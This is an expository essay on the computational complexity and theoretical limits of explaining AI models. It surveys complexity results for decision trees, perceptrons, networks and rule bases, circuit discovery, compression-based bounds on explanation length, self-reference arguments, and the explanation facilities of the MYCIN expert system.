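A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are harder than anything in P, that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete problems are the hardest of these.

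### Trees, single units and layered networks

Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches may rejoin. No path through it tests the same condition twice. A perceptron is a single threshold unit. A multilayer network has hidden layers between its inputs and output. The table also includes the simpler query of whether a proposed reason is sufficient.

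| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | in P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed reason | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | in P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model "more interpretable" than another for a given query if the query falls into an easier complexity class for the first kind. Decision diagrams are more interpretable than multilayer networks for all four queries, and perceptrons are more interpretable than multilayer networks for the first three. Neither diagrams nor perceptrons are more interpretable than the other overall. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that this is the definitive meaning of "interpretable". Their definition measures how much computation an explanation takes, and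 a person might still find the explanation useless.

Perceptrons are easy to query because a program can sort the conditions by how much changing each one lowers the total, instead of searching through their combinations. The trained approval unit, for example, has weights of 2, 1 and 3 and a threshold of 2, so the input 1, 1, 0 gives a total of 3 and is approved. To reverse the decision, the program first changes the condition that lowers the total most. Removing A lowers it to 1, which results in a refusal. To find a sufficient reason, the program fixes conditions in the same order and calculates the lowest total possible whatever the values of the rest. With only A fixed, the total could be as low as 2, which is not above the threshold. With A and B fixed, it is at least 3, so A and B are a sufficient reason.

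Counting is harder because a program may have to distinguish a huge number of different totals. If the weights are small whole numbers, the program can count quickly by recording how many combinations produce each total.

For a tree, a program can start at the leaves and work upwards. The tree for the approval rule tests C, then A, then B. At each test, the program works out how many conditions of the input 1, 1, 0 would have to change to reach a refusal from there. The answer is one at the test of B and still one at the top. The program can count completions in a similar way, by adding up those that reach each approving leaf.

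Multilayer networks have no such shortcut in general. As the first section explained, they can imitate any formula, so determining whether a network ever outputs 1 is as hard as satisfiability. Checking a sufficient reason can require solving this problem. For example, if a network outputs 0 on one input, an empty set of conditions is a sufficient reason for that output only if the network outputs 0 on every input.

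A few layers are enough to make all of these queries hard. Barceló and colleagues separated shallow networks from deep ones with a finer analysis that treats the permitted number of changes as a small parameter. Under a standard type of assumption, the smallest-change query is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights do not have too many digits.

### Large sets of rules

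A tree or a network can be written by hand or learned, so the table does not compare written rules with learned models. It also leaves out the most familiar kind of rule base, a list of if-then rules in which any one rule is enough for approval. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form (DNF). The approval rule has this form, with "A and B" as one rule and "C" as the other.

Checking whether such a list approves every request is called the DNF tautology problem, and it is coNP-complete. To see why, take a formula whose satisfiability is in question:

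(A or B) and (not A or C)

The formula fails if either bracket fails. The first fails when neither A nor B holds, and the second when A holds and C does not. Each case becomes an approval rule:

approve if neither A nor B holds

approve if A holds and C does not

These rules refuse exactly the requests that satisfy the formula, so they approve every request if and only if the formula cannot be satisfied. The same translation works for any formula that joins "or" clauses with "and", and satisfiability is NP-complete for formulas of that form. A fast way to check whether a rule base approves every request would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

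The other queries are hard for rule lists too. Counting the refused requests means counting the assignments that satisfy the formula, which is #P-complete. The smallest-change query is hard even if every rule is as simple as "approve if documents 3 and 8 are present". If an applicant has submitted every document, reversing the approval with the fewest changes means removing as few documents as possible so that every rule loses at least one of its two. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues used it to prove the same query hard for networks. Their proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks starts from a problem about DNF formulas that Christopher Umans had studied.

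Trees are easier to query than if-then rules because their paths do not overlap. In the tree for the approval rule, one path covers the four inputs with C and another covers the single input with A and B but not C, so the tree approves 4 + 1 = 5 inputs. The if-then rules cover four and two inputs, but both cover the input 1, 1, 1, so adding 4 and 2 would count it twice. With thousands of overlapping rules, correcting for every overlap can take exponentially long.

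Someone could rewrite the rules as a tree, but no method can do this quickly for every rule list unless P and NP are equal. Such a method would solve the DNF tautology problem, because a program could convert the rules and check whether the tree had a leaf labelled "refuse". A tree learned from data can therefore be much easier to query than a list of overlapping rules written by a person.

### Hard questions about decision trees

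Some problems are also hard for trees, including finding the smallest sufficient reason. The path an input takes always gives a sufficient reason, but it may include unnecessary conditions. For example, the input 1, 1, 0 follows the path "not C, A, B", although A and B are enough. A program can quickly check whether it can drop a particular condition, but it may have to compare a very large number of sets of conditions to find the smallest reason.

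Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, designed a logical language for asking such questions. A bank could use it to ask whether its model would ever lend to a married person without children. Arenas and colleagues call an input stable if changing any one condition leaves the decision the same. For the approval rule, 1, 1, 1 is stable but 1, 1, 0 is not. They proved that it is NP-hard, even for decision trees, to decide whether a partly specified input can be completed so that it is both approved and stable. If C is fixed at 0 in the approval rule, no completion is both, because the only approved input is 1, 1, 0, which is not stable.

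A tighter restriction on form removes this difficulty. Suppose every path through a diagram tests all the conditions in the same order, and the number of nodes that test any one condition stays below a fixed limit. Arenas and colleagues proved that a program can then answer any fixed question in their language in polynomial time. The limit leaves the program only a few possible positions in the diagram to track after each condition.

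They also tested a program for a simpler set of questions, which can be answered for trees in polynomial time. They ran it on 24 trees with up to 350 conditions and 1,000 leaves, using 60 random questions. The average answer took about 0.2 seconds on a cheap personal computer, and none took more than 2.5 seconds. The test did not include the NP-hard question about stable approvals.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), a preprint, gives an example of a learned model whose form makes an audit possible. The model is a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to keep all the model's predictions unchanged, but across all 4¹⁶ possible inputs (about 4.3 billion), it needed 15.

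The audit did not have to run the model on every input. Each leaf of the tree covers a range of values for each block and makes one prediction. Removing a block is unsafe if two leaves with different predictions have overlapping ranges on all the remaining blocks, because two inputs would then look the same but need different answers. A program can find such cases by comparing pairs of leaves. Simas proves that, for an arbitrary logic circuit, checking whether even one of its inputs can be safely removed is coNP-complete.

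### Finding circuits inside a network

All these queries concern how inputs affect outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for the set of parts in a network that produces a behaviour, which they call a circuit. In the two-unit approval network, for example, unit h and its connection to the output unit handle every request in which C is absent.

To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually replace the outputs of every part of the network outside it with zeros or average values. The circuit is faithful if the network's output stays close to the original on the inputs of interest. A network with n parts has 2ⁿ possible circuits, so even a small image network with 72 filters, each of which detects one kind of local pattern, has about 5 × 10²¹.

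In a 2025 conference paper, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed the complexity of finding circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites their work for the conclusion that the problem is intractable in its naive form. Finding the smallest circuit that is faithful on all inputs resembles finding the smallest sufficient reason. Both require choosing a small set that works in every case, and even checking one choice can be hard.

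Researchers can make the search easier by accepting a circuit that is not the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the options with a network of six parts and two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Part 1 copies x₂, and parts 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Parts 4 and 5 each output 1 if the inputs differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂.

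| Standard for a faithful circuit | Example | Number of checks for n parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | all six parts | about log₂ n |
| Removing any one part breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 | up to about n² |
| Removing any group of parts breaks it | 2 and 4 | n, under the condition below |
| No faithful circuit has fewer parts | 1 | up to 2ⁿ by brute force |

Adolfi and his co-authors introduced the weakest of these standards and a quick way to meet it. The program removes half of the parts. If the circuit is still faithful, it removes more, and otherwise it puts some back. It keeps halving the range until it finds a point where removing one more part breaks the circuit. For 72 parts, this takes at most seven checks. But as the example shows, the result may include many parts that do nothing.

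The third standard needs only n checks if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The example violates this condition, because part 1 is faithful by itself but parts 1 and 2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues identified types of check for which the condition holds.

### Circuits with guarantees

Most methods for finding circuits test them only on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network has a certain property over a whole range of inputs. They joined each network to a copy of the proposed circuit, gave both the same input, and used the verifier to check whether their outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance. The range covered all small changes to the pixel values of a few test images.

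They compared this method with ordinary sampling on four small image networks. Both methods started with the full network and removed parts one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit passed the check.

| Network's task | Parts in network | Average parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that passed verification | Average parts in verified circuit | Average time for verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
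| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The sampling method took less than half a second on average, but more than half of its circuits failed verification on each network. The verified circuits were only slightly larger. However, their guarantee covers only inputs very close to the chosen images and not, for example, every possible picture of a traffic sign.

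For the digit network, Hadad and colleagues could sometimes prove that a circuit was the smallest possible. Suppose, for example, that removing neurons 3 and 7 together breaks the network. Then every faithful circuit must contain at least one of them, as long as adding neurons to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A program can collect many such groups and find the smallest set that includes at least one neuron from each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set, and in some runs the circuit they had already found was exactly this size. Finding the smallest such set is itself NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it quickly.

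*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a different property on much larger networks. Researchers usually find a circuit for a concept such as "crocodile" from a set of example images, and replacing a few images can change the result. Anani and colleagues run an existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts it selects consistently. Their usual settings for images leave about 60% of the examples out of each subset and keep the parts that appear in more than 95% of the resulting circuits. This guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the certified parts. Larger sets of examples allow guarantees against more changes.

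This method works on ResNet-101, a standard image network, and on GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model. Caching intermediate results keeps it to about 2.4 times the running time of the original method. One GPT-2 task tests whether the model can continue a sentence with a larger number. On that task, the certified circuit used 1% of the connections between the model's parts, compared with 4% for the uncertified circuit, and both were correct on every test question.

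The guarantee ensures that the circuit stays the same, but not that it is faithful to the network. For images, Anani and colleagues measure how often the circuit for a class recognises pictures of that class. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, while the full network scored 7%. The circuits gave the right answer on many photographs that the network got wrong, so they did not reproduce its behaviour. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the circuits explain the network, although their greater stability is an improvement.

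*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. Anani and colleagues have since obtained stability guarantees for complete networks of moderate size, but Hadad and colleagues' verified circuits still come from networks with at most 72 parts.

### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness results concern the worst case, and researchers prove them by constructing networks that encode difficult formulas. Training on photographs or text may rarely, if ever, produce such networks, so the queries could be much easier for the networks people use. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for research into what makes a model hard to interpret in practice.

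Experiments by Hadad and colleagues show that the gap can be large. Verifying their kind of network exactly is NP-hard, and they gave the verifier only 45 seconds per query. When they tested the finished circuits, between 1% and 5% of the checks ran out of time.

However, success on small networks does not show that a method will work on large ones. If the time doubled with every ten additional parts, a network with 1,000 parts would take about 10²⁸ times as long as one with 72. Four networks are too few to show how quickly the time grows.

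Questions about a trained system can also be hard to answer because of what the system has learned to do. Suppose a language model can reliably check whether a proposed assignment satisfies a given formula. Finding out whether any assignment would make the model answer "yes" is then the same as finding out whether the formula is satisfiable. The question is equally hard for a short rule-based program that checks assignments, even though anyone can read its code and follow each step.

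Rule bases can be easier to query in practice than the DNF tautology result suggests. People often write separate groups of rules for separate topics, so a program can analyse each group independently. Arenas and colleagues also note that the best-performing decision trees on standard datasets rarely have more than 1,000 nodes. An exponential method may be practical for a small enough tree.

An approximate answer can also take much less computation than an exact one. Counting the approved completions exactly is #P-complete for networks, but testing random completions gives an estimate of the approved share. About 18,500 samples are enough to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of conditions or whether the system consists of rules or weights. As with rare failures, though, a sample will almost certainly miss extremely rare approvals. Barceló and colleagues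 proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always estimate the count for a multilayer network to within a small percentage of its true value. Such a method would have to distinguish a network that approves nothing from one that approves a single input, which would again solve satisfiability.

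## How short a faithful explanation can be

A program with unlimited computing time might find a complete explanation of a network, but the explanation could be too long for anyone to read. Several recent papers argue that such length is unavoidable for capable AI systems. Some rely on theorems about data compression, others on the history of expert systems.

### The complexity gap

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. Most million-bit strings have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between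 the two languages. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it for every input. Rao (2025) uses this measure in *The Limits of AI Explainability* to prove a "complexity gap" theorem. If an explanation is simpler than the model by more than a constant, it must be wrong about the model's output for at least one input. The proof treats the explanation as a program that predicts the model's output. If that program were right about every input, it would compute the same function as the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation by more than a constant.

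The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model's function, which may be far shorter than the model. If someone added a million units to the approval unit and their effects always cancelled out, "(A and B) or C" would still explain its decisions exactly. The number of weights in a network or rules in a rule base therefore sets only an upper limit on how long an exact explanation needs to be.

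The theorem also allows an explanation that is wrong about just one input. If a function gives a random yes or no for each combination of n conditions, Rao's proof shows that any explanation shorter than about 18% of the table of all 2ⁿ answers gets at least a quarter of them wrong. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is false. A program that stores three quarters of the table and answers "no" everywhere else is wrong about only an eighth of the inputs.

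Rao describes an explanation for smooth functions that divides each input's range into intervals and lists one output for each combination. With ten intervals per input, two inputs need 100 entries and a hundred inputs need 10¹⁰⁰. Rao considers this exponential growth intrinsic to explaining smooth functions, but it can hold only for the hardest of them, since the average of a hundred numbers is also a smooth function and has a one-line formula.

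### A bound from data compression

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, May 2026) presents an inequality that also takes the model's accuracy into account. It relies on the fact that anyone who can predict data well can also compress it. Suppose a model gives four possible answers the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The answers can be encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111, so that likelier answers get shorter codes and no code is the beginning of another. In general, an answer with probability Q needs a code of about log₂(1/Q) bits. For the correct answer, log₂(1/Q) is the model's loss, which is low when the model is accurate.

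Suzuki and Wang call an explanation of the model's response to an input x completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer, as precisely as anyone wants. Such an explanation makes it possible to reconstruct the correct answer y from x and its code:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probability of each possible answer.
2. Work out the codes that follow from these probabilities.
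3. Find the answer whose code matches the one for y.

The decoder, the explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x. This program can't be shorter than the complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest program that does so. Therefore

length of explanation + loss ≥ complexity of the answer given the input − small terms

The small terms are a constant, mainly for the decoder, and a few bits to mark where the explanation ends. If the answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's loss is 2,000 bits, the explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits. Marking its end takes about 26 bits, which hardly changes the result. At 7 bits per character, 8,000 bits is about 200 words of English. For a better model, with a loss of 500 bits, the explanation would need at least about 9,500 bits.

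Suzuki and Wang conclude that no system in a complex environment can perform well and also have an explanation that is both understandable and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and designing regulation that assumes explanations will leave something out.

The proof covers any program that turns inputs into outputs, whatever its architecture and whether or not it uses random numbers, so it applies to rule bases as well as networks. The text of a rule base is a completely faithful explanation of what the rule base does. So where the inequality rules out a short explanation of an accurate network, it also rules out a short rule base with the same accuracy.

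### How much the inequality requires

An answer's complexity is at most its length plus a constant, because a program can store the answer and print it. This limits the length of explanation that the inequality can require. Suzuki and Wang use an average of 4.6 characters per English word. Counting spaces, a 500-word reply then has 2,800 characters, or 19,600 bits at 7 bits per character.

| Output | Most that the inequality can require, apart from the constant | The same number of bits as English text | Reading time |
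|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 1 bit | one character | less than a second |
| a 500-word reply | 19,600 bits | 500 words | 2 minutes |
| a colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 25 million bits | 640,000 words | 45 hours |

The inequality therefore never requires an explanation of a single response to be much longer than the response, so anyone who can read a 500-word reply can also read an explanation of about that length. For a decision such as approving a request, the minimum length is almost zero.

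The definition of faithfulness is easy to satisfy without explaining much. If a model always gives the answer y to the input x, then "it answers y with certainty" counts as a completely faithful explanation, although it gives no reason for the answer. The definition concerns what a model outputs and how often, not how it arrives at the output. Suzuki and Wang note that if one adds the model's internal values to its output, the theorem covers those too.

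An image could in principle require a very long explanation, but much of its complexity may come from details that no model can predict. Such details raise the image's complexity and the model's loss by the same amount. For example, a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses typically has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and the best possible predictor has a loss of 1,000 bits, so the difference is about zero. The explanation of that predictor is very short, since it only has to state that heads and tails are equally likely.

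No model can have a lower average loss than the entropy of the answers, which is the average loss of a perfect predictor. According to a theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), average complexity exceeds entropy by at most the complexity of the answers' probability distribution, plus a constant. So on average the inequality cannot require an explanation much longer than a description of that distribution.

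Such a description may still be very long. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that average complexity and entropy can differ greatly when the distribution is complex. Suzuki and Wang give an extreme example in which the only correct answer is one long random string. The entropy is zero because the answer is certain, and a model that has stored the string can have zero loss. But any completely faithful explanation of this model must contain the whole string in some form.

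An explanation of an entire model must include all such stored facts, because the coding argument also works for a long list of questions. Suppose a model has stored the birthdays of a million people. A random birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the total complexity of the answers is about 8.5 million bits. If the model's loss is close to zero, a complete explanation must be about that long, which would take roughly 15 hours to read. The same bound applies to a table of these birthdays that a clerk typed in.

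Suzuki and Wang assume that people can't interpret an excessively long explanation, whatever it contains. They argue that a long text with regularities has a short equivalent that people could read instead. A table of birthdays has no short equivalent, yet "the system looks up the name in this table" is easy to understand, and anyone can check a single entry. People use telephone directories this way, without reading them all the way through.

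A model's code and weights also form a completely faithful explanation. Seven billion 8-bit weights contain 56 billion bits, which would take over 11 years to read without a break. The inequality does not show how much shorter an equivalent description could be, because that depends on the complexity of the task, which no algorithm can compute in general. Suzuki and Wang suggest that no short program could match a large language model, since nobody could generate text well enough before such models existed. This is a plausible hypothesis about language, but the theorem does not include it.

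### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for a stronger conclusion without calculating any lengths:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
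4. Experience has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
5. So no such set of rules can cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that readable rules cannot capture.

In step 3 of the argument, "expert system" means any set of readable rules, whatever its size or source. In step 4, it means the systems people built by interviewing experts and writing down what they said. The failure of those systems does not show that every possible set of rules would fail. Even early rule bases were not always small or handwritten. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) reported that two rule-based systems had learned over 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly.

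Cheng could reply that rules are readable only if a person can take in the whole set. Step 4 would then have to mean that no set of rules that small can match a large language model. This may well be true, but it is a claim about length, and the record of expert systems is only weak evidence for it. It also would not support Cheng's conclusion about valuable capabilities, because each capability might have a short explanation even if a model had too many capabilities for anyone to read an explanation of them all.

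Cheng denies that length is the obstacle. The paper's main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, and so on. Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe this skill, but later argues that discrete rules cannot capture variables that all depend on one another continuously. Describing such a skill in words would be like copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, where the copy can get closer to the original but never match it.

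A language model on a digital computer already calculates with discrete values. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a table of about 4.3 billion if-then rules covers every multiplication of two such numbers, and a short procedure can replace the table. A long enough list of rules can therefore reproduce the model's calculation exactly. Continuous relationships can also have short descriptions. Newton's law of gravitation describes in one line how any number of bodies continuously affect one another's motion. If nobody can use a complete set of rules for a language model, the reason must be the length or complexity of the rules rather than continuity.

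Cheng also argues that a model could not supply the rules itself, because of a limit on self-reference that the next section examines. Cheng recommends using permissions and other external controls to restrict what models can do, rather than relying on alignment alone. This advice is reasonable even if complete explanations exist but are too long to use.

### XCON and the maintenance of readable rules

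One of the best-known expert systems shows what can happen when a readable rule base grows. John McDermott's *R1* (1980) describes a program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its VAX-11/780 computers. The program checked whether a customer's order needed changes for the computer to work, and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. It applied its rules one step at a time, and at each step its stored knowledge was enough to determine what to do next. DEC later called the program XCON.

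*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987. About half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 each working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

An engineer reading one rule per minute would need about 13 eight-hour days to read all 6,200 of XCON's rules, and about 160 of them would have changed by then. Reading each rule separately would not be enough, because one rule can create the conditions under which another applies. About 19 million pairs of rules might have interacted in this way.

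Still, XCON was tiny compared with current models. Even at 300 words per rule, its rule base would have come to about 73 million bits, less than a seven-hundredth of the size of the seven-billion-weight model above. A set of rules that reproduced such a model could therefore be far harder to maintain than XCON, even if every rule were clear.

This supports Cheng's doubts about readable rules in practice, but not the claim that the obstacle is unrelated to length. Soloway and colleagues also studied how hard the rules were to change, which differs from how hard it was to explain a particular configuration. An engineer who wanted to know why XCON had added a cable to an order needed only the rules that had led to that step.

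### Whether distributed networks can be explained at all

Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, argued in 2024 that nobody can ever explain a purely connectionist system. His article, *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, is a BLOG@CACM opinion piece on the website of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Saba holds that explaining an output requires tracing every step of the computation back to the original inputs. A symbolic system allows this because it keeps a structured record of the computation, such as a graph, in which the steps have meanings. In Saba's view, neural networks cannot represent such structures, so he calls talk of progress in explaining them "pure fantasy".

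A network loses information when it adds numbers together. In the trained approval unit, with weights of 2, 1 and 3, a total of 3 can come from A and B or from C alone. But a computer can store the inputs and all the intermediate results, so it can trace any output step by step. Usually, nobody knows what the intermediate numbers mean, and a list of a billion multiplications explains very little. This is a serious difficulty in practice, but to show that it is insurmountable, Saba would have to show that nobody can ever find those meanings, a claim that a single success would refute.

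In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published a study of a small transformer they had trained to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They found that the network represents numbers as angles, adds the angles, and converts the result back to a number. The same method works on a 12-hour clock. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours take up 150 degrees, which makes 420 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

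Nobody programmed this method into the network. No single unit stands for a particular number, and the angles are patterns across many units, so the network is distributed in Saba's sense. Its method still has a short description. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so a program can quickly check every answer. If all the answers are correct, "add the numbers and give the remainder after division by 113" is an exact explanation of what the network computes, however many weights it has. The account in terms of angles also describes how the network computes it.

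Results for larger networks are less complete. The certified and verified circuits in the previous section each cover a single task or category, or come from a very small network. They also count against Saba's claim that no progress is possible, but they leave most of what a language model does unexplained. Modular addition has a short explanation because the task has a short description. A language model stores many unrelated facts, and a complete explanation has to include them.

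## Whether a system can explain itself

The explanations discussed so far come from researchers or from a separate program that analyses the system. A system might also explain itself. Cheng claims that language models cannot, because by Gödel's theorem a sufficiently complex formal system "cannot fully describe itself from within".

Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and the argument for it relies on the system's ability to express facts about its own proofs. The theorem doesn't prevent a system from describing its own axioms and rules in full, and programs can describe themselves too.

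### How a program can print its own code

A complete self-description seems to need a description of the description, and so on without end. The following instruction avoids the regress:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Carrying out this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The quoted part does not need to contain a copy of itself, because the reader uses it twice, once as plain text and once as a quotation.

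Stephen Kleene proved a general result of this kind, the recursion theorem, in 1938. Suppose that f is any program that does something with the text of a program and an input x, such as printing the text or counting its lines. The theorem guarantees that some program does the same thing with its own text. To build it, take any program r that accepts two inputs, and let s(r) be this program:

on input x, run r on the text of r and x

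Producing s(r) from r only involves joining pieces of text. Next, write a program q:

on inputs r and x, work out the text of s(r), then run f on that text and x

The program s(q) has the required property. On input x, it runs q on q's own text and x. Then q computes the text of s(q), which is the program now running, and passes that text to f.

The construction works whether f consists of rules or contains a trained network. A network's complete description is its weights and the short program that runs them, and an agent with access to its own files can read both. A network cannot print billions of weights in a single forward pass that returns one token, just as a rule base that returns only "approve" or "refuse" cannot print its rules.

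Cheng also considers whether a larger system could explain a language model, and objects that something would then have to explain the larger system. But people can check an explanation without understanding the system that produced it. For example, they can test a proposed rule for modular addition on every pair of numbers. Cheng also cites a theorem that a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm must be uninterpretable on certain objects. Even if the theorem is correct, it does not establish that a model's own computation is one of those objects.

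As the previous section showed, a reader learns very little from a printout of seven billion weights. The obstacle is the printout's length, not self-reference.

### A question with no right answer

Self-prediction is more limited than self-description. Suppose a system must answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If it answers "yes", it has predicted a "no" that it did not give. If it answers "no", it has denied giving that answer. Both answers are wrong, whether the system is a rule base, a neural network or a person.

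Someone else can answer the question correctly. If a program answers "no" to everything, an observer who has read its code can predict the "no". The system can also avoid the error if it is allowed to stay silent or point out that neither reply would be right.

Self-reference alone does not cause the trouble. If the question is "Will you answer 'yes' to this question?", "yes" and "no" are both correct answers. A system can also answer many ordinary questions about its own behaviour. For example, a programmer could add a command to the approval program that reports what it would decide about some request y. The program would run its rule on y and report the result, which would always be right.

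However, a program cannot always use this method on the question it is currently answering. Suppose it did and finished after t steps. It would have simulated its own complete run on that question, which also takes t steps, and then reported the result. This would take more than t steps, which is a contradiction. A program that tries to find its current answer by simulating itself therefore never finishes.

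Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, analyse a version with two systems. One system has to predict whether the other will choose 0 or 1. If P is the prediction and A is the action, the prediction is right when P = A. But the second system learns the prediction before it acts and does the opposite, so A = not-P. The predictor would have to solve the equation

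P = not-P

which has no solution. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a computer can easily be the contrary system. It needs only the rule "choose 1 if the prediction is 0, and 0 if the prediction is 1". A single threshold unit with a weight of −1 and a threshold of −1 does the same, and it makes no difference whether a person or a training procedure set those numbers.

More knowledge would not help the predictor. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Anyone, including the predictor, can then deduce that the contrary system will choose 1. But if the predictor printed 1 instead, the contrary system would choose 0. The predictor therefore cannot print the correct answer even when it can deduce what the contrary system will choose.

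Some philosophers thought the result depended on which system could calculate faster, since a quick predictor might keep revising its prediction in secret until the other system ran out of time. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by requiring the prediction to appear at a fixed moment some time before the action, and under that requirement even a predictor with unlimited computing power fails.

### Popper's arguments of 1950

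Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor can predict all of its own future. In Rummens and Cuypers' summary, one of his three arguments is that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing, and another is that it can't contain enough information about itself.

A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, but a description stored in M − 1 of those bits can distinguish only half as many. So no machine can keep an exact description of its whole memory in only part of that memory for every state it might be in. This is compatible with Kleene's theorem, because a program that prints its own code describes something fixed, while the contents of its memory change as it runs. The limit applies equally to a rule-based program and to a network in a loop.

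Popper's other argument uses Gödel's theorem. He suggested that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer whether the information it then holds is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could make the computer return an error message to all such mathematical questions, which would be perfectly predictable. They also note that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing. The contrary system is a stronger argument because no redesign of the predictor gets around it.

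Takács restates the paradox and concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself. The analysis by Rummens and Cuypers does not support this conclusion. Everything the predictor and the contrary system do may follow from exact laws, and an observer outside their world who told them nothing could predict all of it. Prediction fails only when the prediction itself influences the outcome.

An explanation of a past decision cannot change that decision, so the paradox does not affect the explanation. A system that records the steps of a calculation can report them afterwards, as some early expert systems did. The record doesn't have to include the steps taken to keep it.

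### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN was a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating infections. It worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity and then tried to establish their conditions, which became new goals. It applied further rules to some of these and asked the doctor about others.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN explained itself. During a consultation, it built a "history tree" with a node for each goal. Each node recorded whether MYCIN had asked the user or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and which condition had caused a rule to fail. A doctor could type WHY to move up the tree from the current question to the goal it served, or HOW to move down from a conclusion to its grounds.

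In one example, MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It then lists three properties it has already established and the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. A second WHY brings up the next goal, to identify the organism. When the doctor asks HOW MYCIN established one of the three properties, it displays the rule it used. For another property, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

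These explanations were faithful to how MYCIN reached its conclusions, because it printed the same rules it had run. Each rule combined a few elements from a library of 60, and each element had a template for translating it into English. MYCIN could also explain why it had not done something. If a user asked whether it had considered steroids, it could name a rule that would have used that information and report that one of the rule's conditions was already known to be false.

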